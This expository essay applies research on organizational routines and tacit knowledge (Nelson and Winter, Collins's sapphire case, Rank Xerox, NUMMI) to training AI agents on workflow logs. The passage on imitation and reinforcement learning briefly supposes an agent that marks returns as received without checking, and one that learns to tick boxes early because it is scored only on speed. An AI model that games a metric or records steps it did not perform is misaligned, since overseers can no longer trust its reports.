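# Learning organizational routines from records: what tacit knowledge gets lost

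## Routines, records and agents trained by imitation

An organizational routine is a repeated pattern of action through which several people together complete a task for an organization, such as settling an insurance claim or admitting a hospital patient. Managers have long tried to copy good routines from one site to another, and economists and sociologists have studied why the copies often do worse than the originals. Much of their explanation rests on tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not put into words, or cannot. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence, where developers train agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using software or other tools) on records of people doing office work. An agent must get any knowledge missing from these records elsewhere or work without it.

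### One refund in three versions

A hypothetical online lamp shop has a written refund procedure with five steps. The clerk finds the order and checks that the customer placed it no more than 30 days ago. The clerk then waits for the warehouse to scan the returned lamp, approves the refund (a supervisor must approve refunds above €100), returns the money to the original card and closes the case.

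The shop's software also keeps a workflow log, which is a record of work as a sequence of events, each with a case number, an activity and a time. Some logs add screenshots or keystrokes. This one adds the name of whoever acted and a few details from the screen:

| Case | Time | Activity | Done by | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4417 | 09:02 | Refund requested | Customer | €86.00, message attached |
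| 4417 | 09:05 | Order looked up | Clerk 12 | Ordered 34 days ago |
| 4417 | 09:41 | Return marked as received | Clerk 12 | |
| 4417 | 09:42 | Refund approved | Clerk 12 | €86.00 |
| 4417 | 09:43 | Payment sent | Clerk 12 | Original card |
| 4417 | 09:43 | Case closed | Clerk 12 | |

In these rows, the clerk approved a refund even though the order was four days too old under the procedure. Otherwise the case looks standard, with a fairly long pause before the third row.

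Clerk 12, Marta, did most of the work during that pause. She recognised the customer's postcode and remembered that a courier had mislaid a vanload of parcels for that district. The lamp had arrived three weeks late, so the customer had owned it for less than a fortnight. Marta read the message twice and thought it sounded honest. She rang the warehouse, where a colleague could see the returned parcel on the dock, still waiting to be scanned. The team aims to close refunds within the hour, so Marta ticked "received" herself and went on.

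Marta's case was an exception, a case where following the standard procedure is impossible or would give a bad result. Exception handling means noticing an exception, deciding what to do about it and fixing it. Marta did nearly all of this work between 09:05 and 09:41, and the log has no row for any of it.

### The idea of a routine and its performances

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, the economists Nelson and Winter (1982) made routines central to the theory of the firm. They wanted to explain what firms do without assuming that managers work out the best choice afresh each time. *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, by Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, quotes their definition of routines as "regular and predictable behavior patterns of firms". Elsewhere in their book, Nelson and Winter also use the word for one person's skill, but a pattern that involves several people is harder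 to copy because no single person knows all of it.

Nelson and Winter argue that organizations "remember by doing". They grant that a firm's files matter, but a member who knows the job must also read a stream of signals and link each to the right response. These signals include orders from a superior, a half-finished product arriving at a workstation, a glance from a colleague, and the time of day. An outsider can read the clock without knowing what to do at ten in the morning on the last working day of the month. Even plain instructions rely on local meanings for terms such as "promptly" or "too hot". At the lamp shop, a postcode was a signal to Marta and perhaps to nobody else.

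Nelson and Winter stress how automatic routines become. Later researchers found more variety and effort in them. Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, divided the routine into two aspects. The ostensive aspect is the idea of the routine, or its general form. The performative aspect consists of "specific actions, by specific people, in specific places and times". The two depend on each other, because people need the idea to recognise and repeat the pattern, and the idea gets nothing done unless someone performs it. Marta has an idea of what a refund is for, and case 4417 is one performance of it.

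The written procedure is a third thing, an object that somebody wrote to describe or govern the work. Feldman and colleagues describe how scholars long mistook standard operating procedures for the routines themselves. The log is also an object, a by-product of performances, and people sometimes shape it to hide how the work was done. Feldman and colleagues recall a 1983 study by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman of an office that filed documents in triplicate. The task had seven clearly defined steps but soon became complicated in practice, and the staff used their practical sense to make sure that it would end up looking as if they had followed the sequence. A log that shows every step in order is therefore weak evidence that the work was done that way.

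Logs also become outdated as routines change. In *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, Feldman (2000) described how participants change routines in response to earlier results, by repairing what went wrong or using an opportunity that the last round created. Some of the variation in a log is carelessness, but some comes from people handling exceptions or beginning to adopt a better way of working, and the log alone is seldom enough to tell which is which.

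### Four reasons for a gap in the record

The phrase "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi's favourite illustrations were skills, such as swimming. Swimmers stay afloat largely by keeping some air in their lungs when they breathe out and taking in more than usual when they breathe in, but most don't know they do this.

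Nelson and Winter, who retell the example, add that tacitness comes in degrees and depends on how much effort it takes to put the skill into words. In a few emergencies, people on the ground have used the radio to talk an untrained passenger through landing a small plane, which suggests that a great deal of skill can be put into words when the stakes are high enough. Three obstacles remain. Speech may be too slow for the performance, as with a tennis serve. Performers may not understand why their method works. A description that covers every detail loses the pattern the details form.

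*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, by the sociologist Harry Collins (2001), describes a case in which a good written record was not enough. Physicists needed a mirror material with a high quality factor, or Q, for gravitational-wave detectors. Q measures how slowly a vibration dies away; a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. For about 20 years a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, but until the summer of 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million. The Moscow team had described its method in a book. They hung the crystal from a thread in a vacuum, set it ringing, and let as little energy as possible leak into the thread. In June 1999 a group in Glasgow measured more than 100 million. By then its members had spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, had twice worked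 in their laboratory.

Collins identifies five kinds of tacit knowledge that passed, or might have passed, between the laboratories. For records of office work, it helps to regroup them under four reasons why knowledge is missing, since each reason needs a different remedy.

Probably the most common reason knowledge is missing from a record is that nobody wrote it down, though somebody could have. We can call this knowledge *unwritten*. Marta could describe her call to the warehouse in one sentence, but the software has no field for it. In the sapphire case, Checkhov spent half as long as the Glasgow group pumping out the vacuum chamber during trial runs and kept the best vacuum for the final measurement, a habit that few authors would think to publish. Collins places such omissions partly in a category that includes lack of space in journals, and partly under "mismatched salience", where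 the expert does not realise that the newcomer needs telling and the newcomer does not know what to ask. People can recover unwritten knowledge by asking a good question, if they know to ask it. Readers can still miss a detail that has been printed. The Russian book contained a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, and the short thread mattered a good deal, but a reader could easily assume the drawing was only schematic.

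Other knowledge is *unsayable*: people cannot put it into words even if they want to. The Russian book said that a film of fat, such as pork fat, should lie between thread and crystal, but it could not specify how much. With too much grease the crystal wobbled, with too little the thread stuck and slipped, and a Glasgow experimenter judged the amount by looking at the band the thread left. Collins calls this ostensive knowledge, because people convey it by pointing and showing (Feldman and Pentland use the word in an unrelated sense). A deeper kind, "uncognized" knowledge, resembles a native speaker's grammar, which people pick up only by living among those who have it. Marta's sense that the message sounded honest is also unsayable, but the shop's files hold both the message and her decision. A model trained on enough such pairs might learn the judgement even though nobody stated it. Cho,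 Funk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* that language models can do something close to this.

Some knowledge is *unnoticed*, meaning that nobody knows it matters. Marta's team starts on refunds at nine o'clock out of habit. The courier's van calls at a quarter to nine, so a returned parcel is usually on the dock by the time anyone asks about it, and this protects the shop from paying for parcels that never come back. If a new manager moved refunds to the evening before, losses would rise and nobody would know why. Nelson and Winter observe more generally that performers rely on lighting, air pressure and much else staying within a normal range, and that a performer is "in no position to describe what it is that he relies upon". Polanyi's swimmer fits here better than under the unsayable, because the breathing rule can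 be stated in one sentence once somebody has discovered it. Collins calls this kind unrecognized knowledge and remarks that a visitor can pick up the right habit without either side noticing. Interviews cannot recover such knowledge, but it sometimes comes to light through experiments or when a change of conditions makes the routine fail.

Lastly, knowledge may be *concealed* because someone prefers to hide it. Marta ticked a box before the scan and would rather not discuss that with a supervisor. Experts may also hide what they know because they fear losing ownership or a privileged position, or because they resent being poorly rewarded for sharing hard-won success (Szulanski, 1996, *Exploring Internal Stickiness*).

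Theorists have paid little attention to concealment. Collins calls it "not very interesting" as a philosophical category and groups it with shortage of space. In a later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he distinguishes relational knowledge, which people could describe if they made the effort, from somatic knowledge (bodily skill) and collective knowledge (what people know as members of a society). Secrets are relational knowledge. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) studies this neglected category because, Lynch argues, it shows how unclear the line between tacit and explicit is. The neglect is a mistake for anyone who learns from workplace records, because employers judge people by these records, which gives people reason to shape them. Unlike the other reasons knowledge goes unrecorded, concealment can put a false row into the log, such as the third row of case 4417,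 which is false, or at least premature.

A single gap can have more than one cause. Collins puts the greasing of the thread under three of his five kinds. He also proposes an easy improvement that doesn't require anyone to put the missing knowledge into words: experimenters should report how many attempts a result first took and how many it still takes. In his invented example, a reader who learns that success took 165 runs over 17 months at least knows that the instructions are incomplete and that ten failures don't disprove the result.

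### Causal ambiguity

Even people who perform a routine well may be unsure which parts of it produce the result. Economists call this causal ambiguity. It is uncertainty about the routine as a whole, rather than a single condition that people have overlooked. In *Uncertain Imitability*, Lippman and Rumelt (1982) model how it affects competition. A firm entering an industry in their model cannot know beforehand how efficient its production will be, however careful it is. This uncertainty is enough to keep some firms more profitable than others indefinitely, even without economies of scale or market power.

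Szulanski, who later measured the effect in transfers between units of the same company, explains that under causal ambiguity nobody can say, even afterwards, exactly why a copy succeeded or failed. Nobody can therefore list all the factors involved or say how much each contributes. Unusual features of the new site can also make the causes unclear.

Ambiguous routines can still be copied. *Causal Ambiguity, Complexity, and Capability-Based Advantage*, a formal analysis of a rival who learns by observing, finds that ambiguity is necessary but not sufficient for a lasting capability-based advantage. But the copier can't tell which changes to the routine are safe. If the lamp shop moved its refunds to a new office and dropped the nine o'clock start as a local quirk, nobody in either office could say beforehand whether that was wise.

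### From rows to an agent

Imitation training teaches a model to produce the action that a person took in the recorded situation. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a developer first splits the log into pairs, each made up of a situation (the rows so far, plus whatever else the record holds) and the person's next action. Case 4417 yields five pairs. In the first, a customer has asked for €86 and the clerk looks up the order. In the second, the order turns out to be 34 days old and the clerk marks the return as received.

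For each situation the model assigns a probability to every action it could take. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the recorded action becomes more probable, and repeats this over thousands of cases. If *s* stands for a situation, *a* for the action that the person took, and π for the probability that a model with internal numbers θ gives to that action, training looks for the θ that makes this sum as large as possible:

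$$\sum \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The sum runs over all the recorded pairs and has no term for whether the refund was right. To turn the trained model into an agent, the developer connects it to the shop's software. The model receives the current situation and picks an action, the software carries it out, and the process repeats with the new situation until the case closes.

The second pair shows what can go wrong. The mislaid vanload is hidden context, information that influenced a person's action but is absent from the record of it. The agent can therefore learn that clerks sometimes let late requests through, but not when. Marta marked parcels as received after a telephone call, but the agent learns to do so without one. Few developers start from an untrained model, and a language model that has already learned from a vast quantity of text may well connect late delivery with leniency,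 but it has no information about this van.

A developer could instead put the written procedure in the model's instructions for it to apply, without changing its weights. Managers can inspect these rules and amend them in an afternoon, which they cannot do with a habit learned from ten thousand logs. In the 34-day case, however, an agent that follows the procedure refuses the customer.

Training on outcomes, usually by reinforcement learning, does not require a record of Marta's work. The agent tries actions, a scoring rule grades the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more probable. Such an agent might discover the value of waiting for the van if the score counts payments for parcels that never came back. If the score counts only cases closed within the hour, training favors ticking the box early, and the agent has no colleague on the dock to call first. Developers can combine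 the three methods.

In Feldman and Pentland's terms, the agent gets somebody's description of the routine from the procedure and traces of performances from the log. Neither supplies the idea of a refund that allowed Marta to see that the 34 days did not count. Managers who copied routines between offices, factories and hospitals were in much the same position long before anyone trained an agent. In both cases, the questions are what the record left out, for which of the four reasons, and whether and how anybody could get it back.

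## Rank Xerox: copying sales practices with and without a working example

Companies that run the same operation in several places often get very different results. Szulanski frequently found one unit performing twice as well as a comparable unit of the same firm, and in extreme cases ten times as well. Weaker units don't necessarily catch up by copying stronger ones. William Buehler, then a senior vice president at Xerox, complained that anyone could see a high-performing factory or office but "it just doesn't spread". INSEAD, which employs Szulanski, quotes the remark in *Breaking Down Barriers to Knowledge Transfer*, its profile of him.

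Some of the best evidence on what helps organizations copy routines comes from Rank Xerox, the European subsidiary of Xerox. In *Template Use and the Effectiveness of Knowledge Transfer*, Jensen and Szulanski (2007) followed three successive efforts to spread sales and marketing practices across 15 western European countries over eight years. They asked whether a template makes a transfer more effective. A template is a working example of a routine that a copier can observe and ask about, rather than a description of it.

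### Two successes and a failure

Rank Xerox designed its first effort, Wave I, to improve revenues. The country units had working examples to copy, and the wave succeeded, according to INSEAD's summary of its teaching case on the company. Wave II was more ambitious and aimed to redefine the sales processes. Its planners started from the firm's computer-assisted sales management system and added several practices that nobody had tested or used together before. No unit was running the whole combination, so the countries had only a blueprint to follow, with no working example to visit. Wave II failed so badly that when Szulanski arrived to study it, the company was ready to give up on the project.

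Carlos Camarero, the manager in charge, asked to try Wave II again, but the managing director, Bernard Fournier, refused. Camarero then travelled to Colombia and Dubai to look at a way of selling by telephone. INSEAD's *Rank Xerox (B)* (2004) ends with Camarero having to decide whether to tell Fournier about Dubai's method or drop the idea. Camarero told him, won approval and launched the method under a new name, Telesales, which succeeded within a year. This time, doubters could look at an office where people already sold that way.

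Unlike the sapphire measurements, the Wave II blueprint had no working original. The Moscow physicists knew how much grease to put on the thread, even if their book could not pass the knowledge on, but nobody at Xerox yet knew how the combined practices would affect one another. Even the best salesperson in Europe could not have explained this in an interview, so Xerox could learn it only from a trial. INSEAD's profile credits Szulanski with showing that the firm would have done better to build a working template in a few pilot units first and then use those units as benchmarks.

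### A quasi-experiment with one treatment

Jensen and Szulanski's study of Rank Xerox was a quasi-experiment. The researchers did not assign the treatment, ideally at random, as they would in an experiment, but used differences that arose without them. The treatment was the use of a template, which was present in Wave I, absent in Wave II and present again in Telesales. For the country units, they measured adoption (how far a unit took up the practice) and performance (how well the practice then worked there). Having both measures helps distinguish between reasons for failure. If a unit never really adopts the practice, its staff may lack the skill or may not believe in it. If a unit adopts the whole practice and gains nothing, the design may be bad, or the original may have depended on a condition the new site lacks.

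This on-off-on sequence is stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. Neither a lasting difference between countries, such as language or market size, nor a steady trend can explain why results fell and then recovered. If staff were getting better at transfers, Wave II should have beaten Wave I, and if they were getting tired of head-office projects, Telesales should have done worst. Szulanski and Jensen (2004) also favoured templates in *Overcoming stickiness*, an earlier report on the same study. They added that a working example persuades people to adopt the practice, a benefit the theory had not predicted.

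However, 15 countries and three efforts do not amount to 45 independent tests, because the use of a template varied only between efforts. The company also did not choose at random which effort would have one. Many other things changed between efforts, and any of them could also explain the results. Redesigning a sales process may be harder than selling by telephone. INSEAD's *Rank Xerox (C)* (2004) lists several other reasons for the success of Telesales: its information technology, salespeople who were willing to use computers and did not resist the extra control, and a complete package offered by the company. Szulanski may also have influenced what he was studying, if his advice about pilot units reached the people who planned Telesales.

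A template shows people how to do something and also proves that it can be done. Wave II had no working example because the combination did not yet work anywhere, and the combination might have failed however well the company had described it. To separate the two effects, Xerox would have had to send staff from some countries to Dubai and give others only a manual of what Dubai did. The three efforts include no such comparison. They are good evidence against rolling out an untested combination, but weaker evidence that seeing a proven practice works better than reading a good description of it.

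In the 2006 dissertation *Essays on the Replication of Organizational Routines*, Jensen asked what different methods of transfer have in common. Jensen found that the main mechanisms were reference (having something to check the copy against) and persuasion, and that their effect on the difficulty of a transfer depended on the stage at which the company used them.

### What made 122 transfers difficult

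Szulanski's 1996 survey covers many more transfers, but it doesn't compare copying with and without a working example. More than 60 companies showed interest, and eight, including Rank Xerox, took part to the end. Each company listed transfers of important practices between its units. Szulanski asked for cases that had given some trouble and excluded any practice that one person could perform alone, so that the sample would consist of routines. He then sent questionnaires to the unit that already had the practice, the unit that received it and a third party involved in the transfer. The 271 returned questionnaires covered 122 transfers of 38 practices.

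He called the difficulty of a transfer its stickiness and measured it in five ways. Four scores covered stages of the transfer: the time before the decision to transfer, the preparation before first use, the period of improvement until results were satisfactory, and the period in which the practice became routine. The fifth covered missed deadlines, overspent budgets and disappointed recipients. Respondents also answered questions about nine possible barriers.

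To relate the five scores to the nine barriers, Szulanski used canonical correlation. Ordinary regression predicts one outcome from several factors, and canonical correlation extends the idea to several outcomes at once. If *y*₁ to *y*₅ are the stickiness scores and *x*₁ to *x*₉ the barriers, all on a common scale, the method looks for the weights *a* and *b* that make this correlation as high as possible:

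$$\operatorname{corr}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{5} a_i y_i,\ \sum_{j=1}^{9} b_j x_j\right)$$

The best weights gave a correlation of 0.87. The weight on each barrier indicates how much that barrier contributes once the analysis has taken account of the others:

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks the ability to absorb the knowledge | 0.53 |
| Causal ambiguity | 0.34 |
| Arduous relationship between source and recipient | 0.33 |
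| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Unsupportive organization | 0.10 |
| Practice unproven | 0.09 |
| Recipient does not see the source as reliable | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| Recipient lacks the ability to retain new practices | −0.25 |

Managers at the time mostly blamed motivation, particularly the "not invented here" attitude of units that resent outside ideas. The questionnaire suggests why other factors might matter more. The questions on absorbing knowledge covered whether recipients had the necessary skills, shared a language for discussing the practice and knew who could solve problems with it. A unit without these can be eager to learn and still not know what to ask. For causal ambiguity, respondents said whether they knew why a given action led to a given result, and whether the manuals described precisely what people doing the work did. Paying a unit a bonus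 to adopt the practice would not make the manuals more accurate. The relationship between the two units matters because tacit knowledge often takes many separate conversations to pass on, and these are harder to have when the units are distant or on poor terms.

The negative weight surprised Szulanski because it means that units that were good at retaining practices had more trouble. He points out that the recipients had been using the practices covered by the questionnaires for only four to eight months. At that stage, a unit that is good at retaining practices may mostly be retaining its old ones.

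These numbers call for some caution because the main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires. Many respondents had skipped the questions on deadlines, budgets and satisfaction. When Szulanski left those answers out, he could use 142 questionnaires, and the correlation was still 0.84. The top three barriers kept their order, but the smaller weights changed. The survey also missed most of the transfers that companies had abandoned, where unwilling participants may do the most damage.

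Another problem is that the same people rated both the barriers and the difficulties, sometimes in answer to similar questions. One difficulty question was whether the recipient knew what to ask the source, which is very close to asking about its ability to absorb knowledge. Some of the 0.87 probably comes from this overlap. Szulanski also counts a strained relationship as a knowledge barrier, which is debatable because units that get on badly may also be unwilling to help each other. The survey is strong enough to reject the view that motivation explains nearly everything, but not to prove that it matters little.

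### Copying exactly and adapting later

If nobody can say which parts of a routine produce the result, people copying it have a reason to reproduce even the parts that look pointless. Szulanski developed this argument with Sidney Winter, Nelson's co-author. *The Replication Dilemma Unravelled* (D'Adderio, 2014) explains that changes make it harder to compare the copy with the original, and people need that comparison to find out what has gone wrong.

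If a new site changes ten things and its results are poor, the cause could be any of the ten changes or a bad interaction between any of the 45 pairs. A site that has tried to change nothing can look for the differences that remain and remove them one by one. Once it performs as well as the original, it can make a single change, watch the results and undo the change if they get worse. *Replication of Routines and Capabilities* (Friesl and Larty, 2010), a review of this research, cites a formal analysis by Rivkin in which even small departures from the original can ruin a copy when the environment is complex.

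The chip maker Intel has a policy of this kind, known as "Copy Exactly". According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*, Intel uses precisely the same wall paint in all its chip plants to keep manufacturing defects to a minimum. Nobody at Intel has to believe that the paint's colour or chemistry matters, because buying the same paint costs much less than finding out which features of a plant can vary without causing defects.

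Exact copying is therefore one of the few remedies for unnoticed knowledge, because it can work without anyone discovering what the knowledge is. A lamp shop with Intel's policy would have kept its nine o'clock start when it moved to a new office, even though no one knew the reason for it. But a company can copy only its own practices and property, such as timetables and paint, and not its surroundings. If the courier's van in the new city comes at eleven instead of a quarter to nine, the shop keeps the nine o'clock start but loses its benefit.

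That is the best argument for adapting a routine to its new site, and there are others. Local staff know their market. Western companies selling shampoo in India, an example from the *Review*, may need smaller packs at lower prices. D'Adderio adds that copying too closely can keep out improvements and provoke resistance from the people who do the work. Friesl and Larty cite Cox and Mason's research on franchises, which found that outlets had to adapt to local markets to compete, although the franchisor tended to stop any change that affected the core of the business.

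Several studies have tried to find out which side is right. In *Reproducing Knowledge*, Winter, Szulanski and colleagues (2012) examined whether outlets of a large franchise were more likely to fail when they departed from the template. The outlets sold photocopying, office supplies and business services in the United States, mainly to small firms and people working from home. According to the *Review*, which covered an earlier version of the research, the sample included nearly 2,500 outlets. All opened between 1991 and 2001, and 111 closed in that period. The researchers had each outlet's revenue by type of product or service.

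D'Adderio cites this study as evidence that changing a complex and poorly understood formula can harm performance. How much this matters to an owner depends on the rate of closure, which was low, at about 4.4 per cent. Even if departing from the template doubled that risk, more than nine in ten of those outlets would have stayed open. Poor performance may also partly explain the departures, since an outlet that is losing customers has good reason to try selling something new.

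Cross-border transfers provide similar evidence. Jensen and Szulanski (2004) analysed 122 transfers in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices in Cross-Border Knowledge Transfers* and found, contrary to their expectation, that adaptation made transfers harder, whereas theories of international business recommend more adaptation the more the two countries differ. This is probably not fully independent evidence, because the 1996 survey covered the same number of transfers and the data are likely the same. The 1996 questionnaire also counted unnecessary modifications by the recipient as one sign of a difficult transfer. If the 2004 analysis used the same scores, part of the link between adaptation and difficulty came from how difficulty was measured.

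Timing may reconcile some of these findings. Jensen's dissertation reports that moderate adaptation goes with better performance, but that any adaptation early or late in a unit's life does harm. According to Friesl and Larty, Szulanski and Jensen later found that exact copying improved performance most just after a unit started, and that the benefit then faded. Both findings support copying first and adapting later. The harm from late changes is harder to explain, unless units already in decline make changes out of desperation.

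But waiting is not always possible. D'Adderio spent three years observing an electronics company as it moved the production of a computer server between sites. Freezing a complex process during a transfer can mean leaving it unchanged for months or years, which is a long time for such a product. The staff used one set of practices to stay in line with the original and, at the same time, another to make improvements, and they shifted the balance between the two as the transfer went on.

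How well the people copying a practice understand it also matters. Szulanski and Jensen (2006), in *Presumptive adaptation and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer*, criticise the presumption that a company can modify a practice and then fine-tune it without consulting a working example. That presumption is less risky for people who know the reason for each step. *Adaptations to Knowledge Templates in Base-of-the-Pyramid Markets* studied entrepreneurs running very small businesses in poor communities, who had to alter a template because they lacked resources. Those who talked to technical experts who understood why each practice was there could get better results, while talking to fellow entrepreneurs had more varied effects. Baden-Fuller and Winter (2005), in *Replicating Organizational Knowledge*, use the histories of two organizations to discuss how firms can copy a practice from principles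 alone, without referring directly to a working example.

On this evidence, exact copying is the better way to begin when nobody can explain why the original works and the original is still available to consult. The case for it weakens when somebody knows why the original works, or when the routine depends on surroundings the copier cannot reproduce.

### Going back to the original

Friesl and Larty object that much of this research treats a template as a fixed object to be discovered. People perform a routine a little differently each time, so a visitor who watches for a day sees only some of the variations. This is a good reason to distrust a single visit, but also a reason to distrust a manual, since its author may have watched for no longer and rereading it won't show the reader any more variations.

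The writer of a manual has to guess what readers will want to know, and copiers often learn what to ask only after the copy has gone wrong. Imagine a sales office in Lisbon that has adopted Telesales and finds that customers keep hanging up. Its manager can listen to calls in Dubai, notice that the sellers there wait longer before mentioning a price, and ask why. The sellers may give a confident explanation that is wrong, or may never have noticed the pause. Friesl and Larty report a finding by Szulanski and others that recipients who trust the source absorb more but are less vigilant, and that this trust does harm when causal ambiguity is high. But because the Dubai office still sells by telephone, its manager can have half the team mention the price sooner for a week and compare how often customers hang up on each half.

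## General Motors and Toyota: copying the stop cord without the response to it

In 1984 General Motors (GM) and Toyota set up a joint car plant in Fremont, California, that ran on Toyota's methods. GM owned half of the plant and joined the venture to learn those methods, but Helper and Henderson (2014) report in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* that GM took more than two decades to use them consistently. Toyota's methods included a cord beside the assembly line for workers to pull when they saw a problem. GM installed cords in other plants too, but at some of those plants workers were reprimanded for pulling the cord.

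### The plant at Fremont

GM had run the Fremont plant, one of its worst, from 1963 to 1982. By the end, absenteeism was 20 to 25 per cent, and the union had more than 700 unsettled grievances, or formal complaints against management. The new company, New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), hired about 85 per cent of its hourly workers from the old plant, including the entire union leadership. For *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (1992), Adler interviewed managers, workers and union officials to find out what had changed.

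Unlike Rank Xerox in its failed second wave, Toyota had a working original to copy, its Takaoka plant in Japan. About 450 team and group leaders trained at Takaoka for three weeks, partly on the assembly line. Toyota also sent 30 to 35 managers and coordinators to California for three to five years, and 30 to 60 trainers for three months.

Adler's productivity figures come from John Krafcik, who had worked at NUMMI as a quality engineer. They compare NUMMI in 1986 with the old Fremont plant in 1978, with Takaoka, and with a GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts:

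| | GM Fremont | GM Framingham | NUMMI | Toyota Takaoka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per car | 43.1 | 40.7 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| Hours adjusted for differences in the cars and equipment | 29.1 | 30.8 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Reliability score from *Consumer Reports* | 2.6–3.0 | 2.1–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.8–4.0 |

(Adler's draft prints 48.5 as the adjusted total for Fremont, evidently a misprint, because its two components add up to 29.1.)

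The unadjusted hours fell by more than half and the adjusted hours by about a third, so a good part of the raw improvement reflects changes in the plant's products and equipment. The rest is still a large gain for mostly the same workforce. Absenteeism fell to about 3 per cent, and workers filed only about 30 grievances in the first four years. They also agreed that they were working harder than before.

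### From the pull to a new procedure

The cord is the visible part of a routine for handling exceptions. Adler describes how it worked at NUMMI, and Spear and Bowen (1999), in *Decoding the DNA of the Toyota Production System*, fill in the general pattern from a four-year study of more than 40 plants. At Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, for example, a worker has 55 seconds to install a front seat in seven set tasks. Marks on the floor divide the work zone into tenths, so a worker who is still on the fourth task at the sixth mark can see that something is wrong. The response then runs as follows:

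1. The worker calls for help at once. Many managers elsewhere prefer people to try to fix a problem alone first, but then it stays hidden, and clues to its cause may disappear.
2. A panel of lights signals the problem while the line keeps moving. The team leader comes over. Everyone knows in advance who has to respond, and that person should solve the problem within the worker's cycle, which for the seat is 55 seconds.
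3. If the leader can fix the problem in time, or can deal with it off the line, a second pull of the cord cancels the first and the line never stops. Otherwise it stops when the next car is due to enter the team's space.
4. A leader who needs help also has a named person to call. In some Toyota plants this chain has up to five links and ends with the plant manager.
5. The worker and leader then look for the cause. The worker may need more training, or the set sequence may be at fault. If help came too late, the signal may have been unclear or the leader may have had too many other calls.
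6. If the sequence is at fault, the team changes it. At NUMMI, team members timed one another with a stopwatch, broke the best performance into small parts, tried to improve each part, and compared the result with the other shift's method. Both shifts then had to use the new standard, to the second, until somebody proposed a better one.

The old Fremont plant had employed 82 industrial engineers to set working methods. NUMMI had none.

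Gary Convis, NUMMI's vice president for manufacturing, estimated that workers on final assembly pulled the cord about 100 times a day and that the line was stopped for about 30 minutes per shift. With two shifts, that is an average of 36 seconds lost per pull. Convis took a gradual fall in both numbers as a measure of better quality, but pulls also become rarer when workers decide that pulling the cord is useless. Bob Silva, a team leader from a union faction critical of management, complained to Adler that group leaders had started to rush over and pull the cord again immediately, sometimes without asking what was wrong. Silva suspected that higher-level managers were counting the lost minutes. Adler's later interviews suggested that the problem was temporary.

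A workflow log of cord pulls could not have shown whether a problem was fixed. If a team leader tightens a loose bolt in 25 seconds and pulls the cord again, the log records two pulls 25 seconds apart. If a group leader ignores the bolt and pulls the cord again, the log also records two pulls, probably closer together. Anyone using the log to learn which responses worked best would choose ignoring the bolt, because it looks faster.

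Spear and Bowen argue that Toyota's hundreds of thousands of visitors mistook tools such as the cord for the system. Toyota treats the tools as temporary answers to particular problems. Spear and Bowen found four rules underneath them. People specify all work in detail, including its timing and its expected result. Every request goes directly to one named supplier or helper. Every product follows one simple path. People make improvements as experiments, at the lowest possible level and with a teacher's guidance. Toyota had never written these rules down, and its workers often could not state them. The workers had learned the rules from supervisors who stood beside them and asked how they did the work, how they knew it was right, and what they did if they had a problem.

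Two outsiders, Spear and Bowen, eventually stated the rules in about a hundred words, so this part of Toyota's knowledge had not been written down, but it could be. Applying the rules is harder. Spear and Bowen report that the system had transferred successfully only where managers were able and willing to teach through the same kind of questioning. One of them had seen this work firsthand during five months on a Toyota team that was introducing the system at a supplier.

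### Cameras, cords and Van Nuys

GM's early attempts at copying focused on what visitors could see. Jeffrey Liker, a professor who advised GM, recalled in a radio programme that a vice president had told a manager to go to NUMMI with cameras, "take a picture of every square inch", and then make a GM plant look the same. MIT Sloan Management Review's *RIP NUMMI & Elevator Pitches* quotes Liker's objection that nobody can photograph motivation or good relations with a union.

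GM also imported separate pieces of the system, such as cords and workstations designed to prevent errors. Inkpen (2008), in *Knowledge Transfer and International Joint Ventures*, explains that this failed because the tools only work within an existing team structure. Without a team leader who is free to come, a cord can only stop the line. Steven Bera, a GM executive who had worked at NUMMI and then several other plants, remembered that in some factories "workers got yelled at when they pulled it". Some plant managers thought workers would pull the cord whenever they wanted a break.

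Helper saw a similar half-copied routine, though one without a stop cord, at a GM parts plant in Trenton, New Jersey, in 1990. Managers had asked workers for suggestions and trained them to chart quality. The workers produced a great many suggestions and charts, but management had assigned nobody to read them, and the workers soon went back to their old ways.

GM sent far fewer people than Toyota had. It lent NUMMI only a small group of managers, 16 at first, for about three years each, partly because of limits agreed with the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator. According to Inkpen, the first managers to return became isolated "itinerants" who had no common language with the colleagues they were supposed to teach.

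The best-known attempt was at GM's Van Nuys plant in Los Angeles, where managers introduced elements of NUMMI's system. The improvement was much smaller than at NUMMI, and the plant soon closed. Lean Blog's *What GM Failed to Learn from NUMMI* (2015) quotes the radio programme's account of the differences. Van Nuys workers made no trips to Japan, their plant had not shut down first, and they did not believe GM's threats to close it. The new system also put about a quarter of the jobs at risk and weakened workers' seniority rights.

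### Other reasons for the failure

The Van Nuys workers could have fully understood the system and still opposed it. Labor Notes (2010), a publication for union activists, objected to how the programme assigned responsibility to workers. It pointed to other unionized plants, such as Mazda's in Michigan, where workers had experienced versions of the system and had the chance to do something about it. An excerpt from the book *Choosing Sides*, printed in Against the Current (1989), calls the system "management by stress". Workers who see it that way are unlikely to volunteer ideas that would eliminate their own jobs.

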